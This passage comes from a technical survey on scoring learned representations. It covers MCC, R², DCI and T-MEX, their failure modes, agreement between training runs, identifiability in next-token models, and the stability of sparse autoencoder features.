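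With a linear probe, a perfect DCI also implies that each source is a constant times one coordinate, so the coordinate has the source's distribution up to scale. To distinguish the two cases, Eastwood and colleagues add a fourth score, explicitness (E). They train probes of increasing capacity and plot the prediction error against capacity. E equals 1 if the simplest probe reaches the lowest error, and it is lower if extra capacity reduces the error. If the simplest probe is linear and the importances meet the condition above, the four scores have the following meanings.

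| Scores that equal 1 | What the coordinates are |
|---|---|
| I and E | The sources multiplied by an invertible matrix |
| D, C and I | The sources up to order and an invertible function of each |
| D, C, I and E | The sources up to order, sign, shift and scale |

E comes closest to detecting a wrong marginal. For the distorted exponential sources, a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.75 and a flexible one reaches 1, so E is below 1. But the value of E depends on the measure of probe capacity, and it doesn't show how the marginal is wrong.

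When scores are imperfect, D depends heavily on the probe. On photographs of a robot arm, Eastwood and colleagues compared the raw pixels with the code of a β-VAE, a VAE variant designed for disentanglement. Changing the probe reversed their ranking. With random forests, the pixels had a D of 0.84 and the β-VAE 0.39. With neural-network probes, the pixels had 0.22 and the β-VAE 0.46.

They also checked which scores predict how useful a representation is, using 30 representations and 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a source is above its median. With simple neural-network probes, performance had a correlation of 0.96 with E and only 0.15 with D. With random forests, the correlations were 0.88 with E and 0.80 with D.

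### Testing the scores themselves

When a trained model gets a poor score, the cause could be the model or the score itself. Joshi and colleagues rule out the model as a cause by not training one. They draw sources, apply a transformation of their choice, and score the result. Since they know exactly how the coordinates relate to the sources, any misleading value must come from the score. Unless they state otherwise, they use 1,000 samples and five sources and average over five random seeds. For R² and DCI, they fit the probe on 80% of the samples and test it on the rest.

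They consider all three scores reliable when the sources are independent, there are as many coordinates as sources, and there are enough samples. They then relax these conditions one at a time.

Correlated sources can inflate MCC. Suppose that two sources have variance one and correlation ρ, and that the learned coordinates are z_1 + 0.5z_2 and 0.5z_1 + z_2. Each coordinate's correlation with its main source is

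(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

For the same blend of two sources, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.89 when the sources are independent and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, because a mixture of two nearly identical sources resembles both. In experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled coordinates. Joshi and colleagues derive that MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1, but this doesn't hold for every blend. If the coordinates are the sum and the difference of the sources, MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, because the difference is nearly unrelated to either source.

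R² stayed at 1 for linear blends whatever the correlation, as it should, because it measures recovery up to a matrix. D fell to nearly zero even under moderate blending. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because the coordinates still contain all the information, but a low D is correct here as a measure of disentanglement. However, D alone does not distinguish an invertible blend from a useless representation, so one also needs I.

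### Missing and surplus coordinates

Another test uses ten sources and a representation that perfectly recovers only some of them. When the representation recovers just one, MCC is still 1 because it averages only over matched pairs. R² drops to about 0.1, the share of sources a probe can predict.

Joshi and colleagues report conflicting results for D. They prove that D and C approach 1 for large samples even if nine of the ten sources are missing, and their summary figure shows perfect disentanglement in this case. But they describe D as declining steadily in the experiment as sources disappear. Different ways of scaling the importances could explain the conflict. In the proof, a missing source has an importance near zero for every coordinate, so it hardly affects the average. Eastwood and colleagues scale each source's importances to add up to one. If only one coordinate remains, it then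 has an importance of 1 for all ten sources, including the nine it cannot predict, and D is 0. In either case I falls to about 0.1, so reporting D without I can hide the loss of sources.

A representation can omit a source without losing information if the other sources determine it. In the circuit example, temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so a representation with only temperature and current is complete. In the experiments, R² and D stayed high when the missing source was a function of one other source, such as its cube. When it depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, none of the scores distinguished this harmless omission from one that loses information.

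Dependence between the sources can also lower D for a perfect representation. If z_2 is the cube of z_1, a flexible probe can predict either source from either coordinate and may divide the importance between the two coordinates.

When a representation has more coordinates than sources, MCC can be too low and D too high. Joshi and colleagues encoded each source by its sine and cosine, which together determine it exactly. Pearson MCC was only about 0.85, because it pairs the source with just one of the two. When they spread each source over ten coordinates, MCC fell to about 0.65, while D stayed near 1. For linear blends of the sources, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per source to about 0.80 with ten, although every coordinate still mixed the sources. R² stayed high for linear codes but fell sharply for one set of nonlinear ones.

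### Random numbers that score well

The last test replaces the representation with random numbers unrelated to the sources. MCC should be near zero, but it can be much higher because it uses the best pairing among many chance correlations. With n samples, a chance correlation is typically about 1/√n, and the largest of m such correlations is about √(2 ln m / n). In the experiments, Pearson MCC was 0.83 for random codes with half as many coordinates as samples, and about 0.3 for codes with a tenth as many.

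Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable when the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. This is only a rough rule, because the MCC expected by chance under their formula depends mostly on the number of samples. It is 0.48 with 10 coordinates and 20 samples but 0.05 with 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, although the ratio is the same. With 400 samples from a language model with 4,096 coordinates, it would be about 0.2.

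R² stayed near zero for random codes because the researchers measured it on samples the probe had not seen. A linear probe with 4,096 coordinates can fit 400 training samples perfectly whatever the coordinates contain, so R² on those samples would be 1. R² is also less stable in small samples. It needed about 500 samples to settle for nonlinear codes, while MCC usually settled by 100.

Joshi and colleagues did not study learned encoders, discrete sources or encoders with random outputs, so it remains open how often these failures affect published comparisons.

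### Sources that cause one another

Causal representation learning assumes dependent sources, so the problem with correlation arises there by design. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, give the example z_2 = a·z_1 + e, where e is independent noise. Suppose that a learned coordinate follows z_1 and contains nothing else about z_2. Its R² for predicting z_2 is still

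a² Var(z_1) / (a² Var(z_1) + Var(e)).

If z_2 = a z_1 + e, where e is independent of z_1, a coordinate that contains only z_1 predicts z_2 with an R² of 0.91 when a = 1, Var(z_1) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.1. A high R² for z_2 therefore doesn't show that the coordinate contains z_2 as well as z_1. Joshi and colleagues found R² robust to correlation because they used all the coordinates together to measure recovery up to a matrix. The problem arises when R² is used to check what a single coordinate contains.

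Yao and colleagues also say that MCC reaches 1 for coordinates that blend two causally related sources. Under Joshi and colleagues' formula, MCC only approaches 1, and only as the correlation becomes extreme.

Their replacement, T-MEX, uses conditional independence. A coordinate that follows only z_1 may be correlated with z_2, but once z_1 is known, z_2 gives no further information about it. T-MEX tests whether each coordinate is independent of each source given all the other sources, and counts the results that differ from the pattern the theory predicts, so 0 is best. Chance errors raise the expected score slightly. If the theory predicts two independences and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a correct model averages up to 0.1.

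Yao and colleagues tried this on simulated data with three hidden sources that influence one another, using a method designed to isolate z_1. They trained model A for 50,001 steps and model B for 51. They made model C by adding 0.2z_2 − 0.1z_3 to model A's coordinate. They scored each model on 50 data sets of 4,096 samples.

| Model | T-MEX | R² for z_1 | R² for z_2 | R² for z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
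| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A's coordinate predicts z_2 well only because z_1 influences z_2. Adding some of z_2 to the coordinate lowered its R² for z_2 from 0.75 to 0.54, although a measure of contamination would be expected to rise. T-MEX ranked the three models correctly, and its scores tracked the error in estimating the effect of one observed variable on another when the coordinate was used to correct for z_1.

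A second experiment used videos of ants, and the experimenters had exposed some of the ants to a pathogen. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers to recognise grooming and kept those with more than 80% accuracy. They then tested whether each classifier's output still depended on the exposure once the true behaviour was known. Classifiers that showed no such dependence gave significantly less biased estimates of the pathogen's effect on grooming (p = 0.0047).

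T-MEX counts errors without measuring their size, so with enough data a trace of z_2 counts the same as an equal blend. It also depends on the chosen test, and no valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence. If some sources determine another, as current and resistance determine voltage, the test can't show whether a coordinate depends on the voltage, because the voltage is constant once the other two are known.

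T-MEX doesn't test the source distributions either, because replacing a coordinate with its cube leaves every conditional independence unchanged. This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as correcting for a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Yao and colleagues show that any invertible function of the confounder is enough for that correction. But if the learned coordinates are the treatment and the outcome, even a change of unit alters the estimated effect. If the true effect of z_1 on z_2 is a and the model returns 0.5z_1 and 3z_2, the estimated effect is 6a, although Pearson MCC is 1.

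### Matching the score to the claim

A score should fall when the learned sources differ from the true ones in a way that the identifiability theorem rules out, and should not change when the theorem allows the difference. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) does this by using MCC for its result about individual sources and R² after alignment for its result about a whole group of sources.

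| Claim | Suitable score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources recovered up to an invertible matrix | Linear R² on new samples | Blending |
| Disentanglement, independent sources | Spearman MCC, or D, C and I with a flexible probe | Wrong distributions |
| Disentanglement, dependent sources | T-MEX, or Spearman MCC on test data with independent sources | Wrong distributions |
| Full identification | Pearson MCC, plus a comparison of marginals after standardising | The true units |

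The third row relies on being able to choose the test data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which evaluates methods for finding concepts inside neural networks, selects the best coordinate for each concept on training data, then measures the correlations on test data in which the concepts vary independently. This independence prevents correlated sources from inflating the score. Using separate test data also removes most of the inflation for random codes, because a coordinate that matched a source by chance in the training data is unlikely to match it again. However, the same coordinate can be selected for several concepts, which the pairing step of the usual MCC prevents.

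Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random representation of the same size on the same number of samples and reporting its score next to the model's. An MCC of 0.6 means little if the random representation gets 0.5. When there are more coordinates than sources, they also advise using several scores and comparing the result with that of a representation that has as many coordinates as sources.

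A report that uses DCI should include all three scores and name the probe. A report that uses MCC should state which correlation it uses, because the choice can change the score. For example, a representation that returns 1 − exp(−z) for exponential sources has a Spearman MCC of 1 but a Pearson MCC of 0.87. Reporting both takes little extra work and helps identify errors in the representation. If Spearman MCC is close to 1 and Pearson MCC is clearly lower, the model has probably separated the sources but distorted their scales, and a plot of each source against its matched coordinate will show the distortion.

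## How can a representation be judged when the true sources are unknown?

MCC, R² and DCI all require the true sources, which are almost never available outside simulations. With real recordings or photographs, a researcher can check how well a model fits new data and whether its coordinates help predict something useful, such as a diagnosis. The researcher can also retrain the model from a different random start and compare the two representations. Agreement between runs is easy to measure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

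### Agreement between runs

Nelson and colleagues define agreement between runs and agreement with the truth in the same terms. Let f and f′ be the encoders of any two models that minimise the expected loss. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of transformations, such as rotations, if the class contains an h for which

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for essentially every observation x. It is structurally identifiable if, for every such encoder f, the class contains an h that brings f(x) within ε of the true sources. Setting ε to zero demands a perfect match. A positive ε gives near-identifiability, which is more realistic for neural networks.

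If two runs each lie within ε of the true sources after a rotation, they lie within 2ε of each other after a rotation. Disagreement between runs therefore gives a lower bound on the error of the worse one. If even the best rotation leaves two runs 0.4 apart on some observations, at least one of them is at least 0.2 from the true sources on some observation, however it is rotated.

Agreement between runs proves much less, because runs that share their data, architecture and loss can also share a mistake. Suppose y is exactly x², x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a researcher fits a straight line. With unlimited data, every run returns y = x − 1/6. But the line's slope is 1 everywhere, while the true curve's slope rises from 0 to 2. Nelson and colleagues use misspecified regression of this kind to separate their two concepts. The triangular decoder in the two-microphone room had the same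 problem, since its code was unique but each coordinate blended both voices.

McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives a historical parallel. In the nineteenth century, foul air predicted outbreaks of disease, so the theory that bad air caused them seemed well supported. Correcting the theory took new evidence that separated smells from microbes, which more observations of the same kind could not provide.

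### Models that predict the next word

For some models, a short proof that involves no sources at all shows when runs must agree. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that choose among candidate answers y for an input x with probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is a list of M numbers that represents the input x, and g(y) is a list of M numbers for each answer y. Image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, where x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or part of one), and f(x) is the representation in the last layer.

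If we divide the probability of answer A by that of answer B, the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)). Two models with the same probabilities must agree on this number for every pair of answers. If M pairs have differences g(A) − g(B) that are linearly independent in both models, they give M linear equations whose solution is f′(x) = Cf(x), where C is an invertible matrix that does not depend on x. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement on the pairs the diversity condition, and it takes at least M + 1 possible answers to meet it.

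Suppose there are three possible next words. One model gives them the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and represents some text as (2, 1). Another gives them (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and represents the same text as (1.5, 0.5). The second model's coordinates for the text are half the sum and half the difference of the first model's, but both models predict the three words with probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%, so we can't tell from the predictions which model has the better axes.

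An invertible matrix preserves some relations, such as parallelism. In many language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the theorem without the diversity condition, and show that under suitable conditions such linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. An invertible matrix can change angles and lengths, so a finding that two texts have similar representations, as measured by the angle between those representations, may depend on the training run.

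Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks match the theorem's result. They compared representations using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of each that correlate most strongly and so ignores linear blending. On small photographs, the similarity between retrained networks rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. Across four sizes of GPT-2 and about 2,000 sentences, the last layers resembled one another more than earlier layers did. But the theorem concerns models that make identical predictions, which GPT-2 models of different sizes do not. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and others that two models can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of predictive error, without having similar representations.

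### Earlier layers and ICA after training

In an autoencoder, or in the earlier layers of a language model, the network processes the representation nonlinearly before producing its output. Nelson and colleagues prove that runs still nearly agree, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, if two conditions hold. The final outputs must be the same in every run, and the rest of the network must stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The error is then at most

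ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the representation space and c depends on its dimension. With L = 0, this is the length-preserving decoder discussed earlier, and the agreement is exact. The bound grows quickly, however. If L is only 0.01, it is already 14% of the diameter times c, so for practical networks one has to measure the agreement.

ICA can often remove the remaining rotation. Nelson and colleagues whiten each trained model's representation and apply ICA to it separately. If the representation has non-Gaussian features that single out a set of axes, ICA finds the same axes in both runs, up to order and sign. They prove that a small disagreement before this step remains small after it. This result holds even if the axes are not the true sources.

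They then measured the disagreement between pairs of networks with the same design and training data. The table gives this as the average distance between the two networks' representations of the same input, as a share of the largest distance between any two inputs. The last two columns use a transformation fitted using both models.

| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips only | ICA first | Best rotation | Best matrix |
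|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

ICA closed between 25% and 59% of the gap between reordering and the best rotation. The language models' linear agreement had an error of 0.131. This is considerable, because most pairs of inputs lie closer together than the most distant pair, although Nelson and colleagues describe the agreement as excellent. They also fitted and evaluated the transformations on the same data, which favours the more flexible transformations.

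To infer from agreement that the true sources have been recovered, they assume that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, and that the true mixing function also nearly preserves lengths. A white square sliding across a black background fits the last assumption, as does the car that slides sideways, but the fit is worse if the square can also vary in size. If the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, moving it the same distance changes the image twice as much.

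On four sets of images with known sources, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA averaged 0.65 on modularity, which measures how far each coordinate carries only one source. The same autoencoder averaged 0.39 without ICA, and the best of three specialised methods averaged 0.59. On photographs of a real robot arm, ICA hardly helped (0.44 against 0.42). QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete codes, scored higher than the autoencoder with ICA on all four sets, with 0.95 against 0.78 on simple 3D shapes. The researchers used the true sources to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the sources are unknown.

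In their last experiment, the true sources were unknown. A masked autoencoder had learned from microscope images of cells, some of which had a gene disrupted. Differences between the plates that held the cells also affected the images. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise disrupted cells on some plates and tested them on others. They scored the classifiers by the chance of ranking a disrupted sample above an untreated one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the six genes, the score was 0.69 for the original representation, 0.72 after whitening and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.70.

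The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so a rotation can affect their performance even though it leaves the information in the representation unchanged. The improvement therefore suggests that ICA's axes line up better with the difference between disrupted and untreated cells. It doesn't suggest that any one coordinate is a biological source. More than half of the gain came from whitening alone.

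### Features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study how language models work internally often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE describes the activity in one layer of a network as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. This resembles a mixture with more sources than microphones, where the features are the columns of the mixing matrix. The true features are unknown, if they exist at all, so agreement between training runs has become an important test.

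Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Just 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They conclude that an SAE usefully decomposes the layer's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They pair the features of two runs one to one and average the absolute cosines between their directions, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest weights, scored 0.80 with 16,384 features on the language model Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK SAEs less stable than those that penalise the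 sum of the weights. But the two studies used different models and sizes, and Song and colleagues chose each SAE's settings to maximise agreement, so the results do not show which type is more stable.

The numbers are also hard to compare because the definitions differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its cosine with some feature there was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Under this measure, a pair with a cosine of 0.69 counts as a failure, but it adds 0.69 to Song and colleagues' average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, which includes two features only if the encoder and the decoder both pair them with each other.

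In theory, sparsity can make the features unique up to order and scale. Song and colleagues use a theorem that guarantees this when the data are varied enough, reconstruction is perfect, every observation combines at most k features, and no two such combinations give the same result. Take the four columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If only one source is active at a time, a recording of (0.5, 0.5) can come only from the third. If two can be active, the last condition fails, because a recording of (0.5, 0.3) could come from the first two sources or from the last two. SAEs on real networks do not reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows the true k.

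Song and colleagues also made artificial data with known features, so that they could compare agreement with truth.

| True features | SAE features | Match with the true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

They describe the match between runs as a practical lower bound on the match with the truth, which it was here. But the match with the truth, like MCC, averages only over matched pairs, so in the second row it leaves out at least 720 true features that the SAE could not represent. The data also had the sparse linear form that SAEs assume, whereas in a real network different runs might learn the same decomposition even though the network does not use it.

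Frequent features are more stable. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments, and that removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they spanned similar subspaces, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where SAEs found the right subspace but not the features within it. PCA has the same ambiguity when two components have equal variance, because the data determine the plane but not the axes in it.

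They also built SAEs from the features that had reappeared most often in earlier runs, and these reconstructed the activity almost as well as ordinary SAEs. Because these features were selected for reappearing, their agreement across runs can't count as independent evidence that they are real. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights had features that seemed interpretable, so a plausible description of a feature isn't independent evidence either.

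*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects on a network's output of removing each of two matched features. On the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. This kind of test is closer to what a user needs, since features that point in similar directions can still have different effects.

### When is a use of the representation safe?

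Xi and Bloem-Reddy judge a model by the tasks it is used for, where a task consists of selecting points in the space of sources and computing an answer from them. A task is identifiable if every observationally equivalent model gives the same answer. This holds if the selected points change with the coordinates and the answer stays the same. Selecting the code of a particular photograph meets the first requirement, but selecting the code (1, 0) does not, because those numbers refer to different objects in different models.

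McCormick applies the same rule to scientific questions and adds an intermediate case, partial identification, in which the compatible models give different answers within a known range.

Retraining a model and repeating the task can expose an unsafe use, but it can't prove that a use is safe, because training may reach only some of the equivalent models. For example, Massidda and Bacciu had to construct an entangled twin of their VAE by hand, although it had the same loss as the original.

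The table applies the criterion to four common uses, some of which come in more than one version.

| Use | What the equivalent models must have in common |
|---|---|
| Naming what a coordinate encodes | Each source in its own coordinate |
| Giving one object a property of another | Each source in its own coordinate |
| Changing a source by a set amount | Each source, with its scale |
| Sampling new observations | Only the distribution of the data |
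| Finding the share of more extreme values of a source | Each source in its own coordinate |
| Counting standard deviations from the mean of a source | Each source, with its distribution |

If a model shows cars at different distances, a user can vary one coordinate, watch the car recede and call the coordinate "distance". The user would give the same name to the exponential, uniform and Gaussian versions of that coordinate, but not to a rotated version that mixes distance with colour. If a language model is identifiable only up to a matrix, a user cannot name single coordinates, but a linear classifier that works on one run also works on an equivalent run after a matching change to its weights.

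A user can change one factor in an image by copying its coordinate from another image's code, for example to give a red car the distance of a blue one. Every disentangled model then produces the same picture. Adding a fixed amount to the coordinate is less reliable because the effect depends on the coordinate's scale. On the uniform scale, adding 0.1 moves one car from 0.5 metres to 0.68 and another from 2 metres to 3.34. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that fixed steps give the same result in two models only if their coordinates differ by a shift, so even a change of unit breaks the agreement. If the models are fully identified, a step of one standard deviation removes the dependence on units, and one picture shows whether the sign has flipped.

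**Sampling.** Drawing codes from a model's source distribution and decoding them gives new observations with the right distribution, by the definition of observational equivalence. This works even for the spiral model, but the user has to draw from the joint distribution of the codes. Suppose a model has rotated the two evenly spread voices by 45 degrees. Each learned coordinate can reach 2, but they can't both reach it at once. Drawing the coordinates separately could produce the code (2, 2), which decodes to recordings of 5.66 at both microphones, even though the second microphone can never record more than 5.20.

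A car at 5 metres is 4 standard deviations above the mean on the original scale, 2.47 on the Gaussian scale and 1.71 on the uniform scale. A rule that flags anything beyond 3 would flag this car only on the original scale, so its result would depend on which model training happened to find. The share of cars that are farther away is 0.7% on all three scales, so a disentangled model is enough to judge rarity by that share. Judging the rarity of a whole photograph by its probability density requires only the joint model, but the result depends on how the data are measured, for example as brightness or its logarithm.

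Noise makes the question about shares harder to answer. In the example with one noisy microphone, the chance that the source lies outside [−1, 1] ranges from 0% to 28% across equivalent models, so the answer is only partially identified.

### Distances without coordinates

A user may care less about the coordinates than about how far apart two observations are. Straight-line distances between codes usually change when the coordinates do. The table compares the distances between three cars in the three equivalent models.

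| Scale | From 0.5 to 2 metres | From 2 to 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 1.5 | 3 |
| Uniform | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The second gap is twice the first in one model, about a quarter of it in another and equal to it in the third.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, measure distances in the space of observations instead. A decoder maps the space of codes to a curved surface in that space. Two equivalent decoders produce the same surface and differ only in how they label its points, so the shortest path along the surface between two observations has the same length in both models. If each centimetre that the car slides changes the picture by the same amount, the lengths for the two gaps in the table are in the ratio 1.5 to 3 in both models.

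The proof requires the decoders to be smooth and one-to-one, to collapse no direction in the space of codes, and to have the same range. Angles and volumes on the surface are then identifiable too. Straight-line distances between codes are identifiable only if the surface can be flattened without stretching.

To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models with different seeds on each of two image sets and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in every model. The models of handwritten digits had a decoder that met the conditions, while the models of face photographs were ordinary VAEs, whose decoders might not be one-to-one. In both cases, distances along the surface varied less between models, relative to their average, than straight-line distances did. They still varied somewhat, as expected of models that fit the data imperfectly.

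The method requires a separate optimisation for each distance, and the result depends on how the user measures differences between observations. When a car drives away from the camera, for example, the distance between two pictures does not correspond to metres on the road. Syrota and colleagues argue that choosing a measure for the data is easier than choosing one for the codes, because data usually come with units. The distances also do not separate the sources. Two photographs may be far apart because of position, colour or both, and the length of the path between them does not determine how much each contributes.
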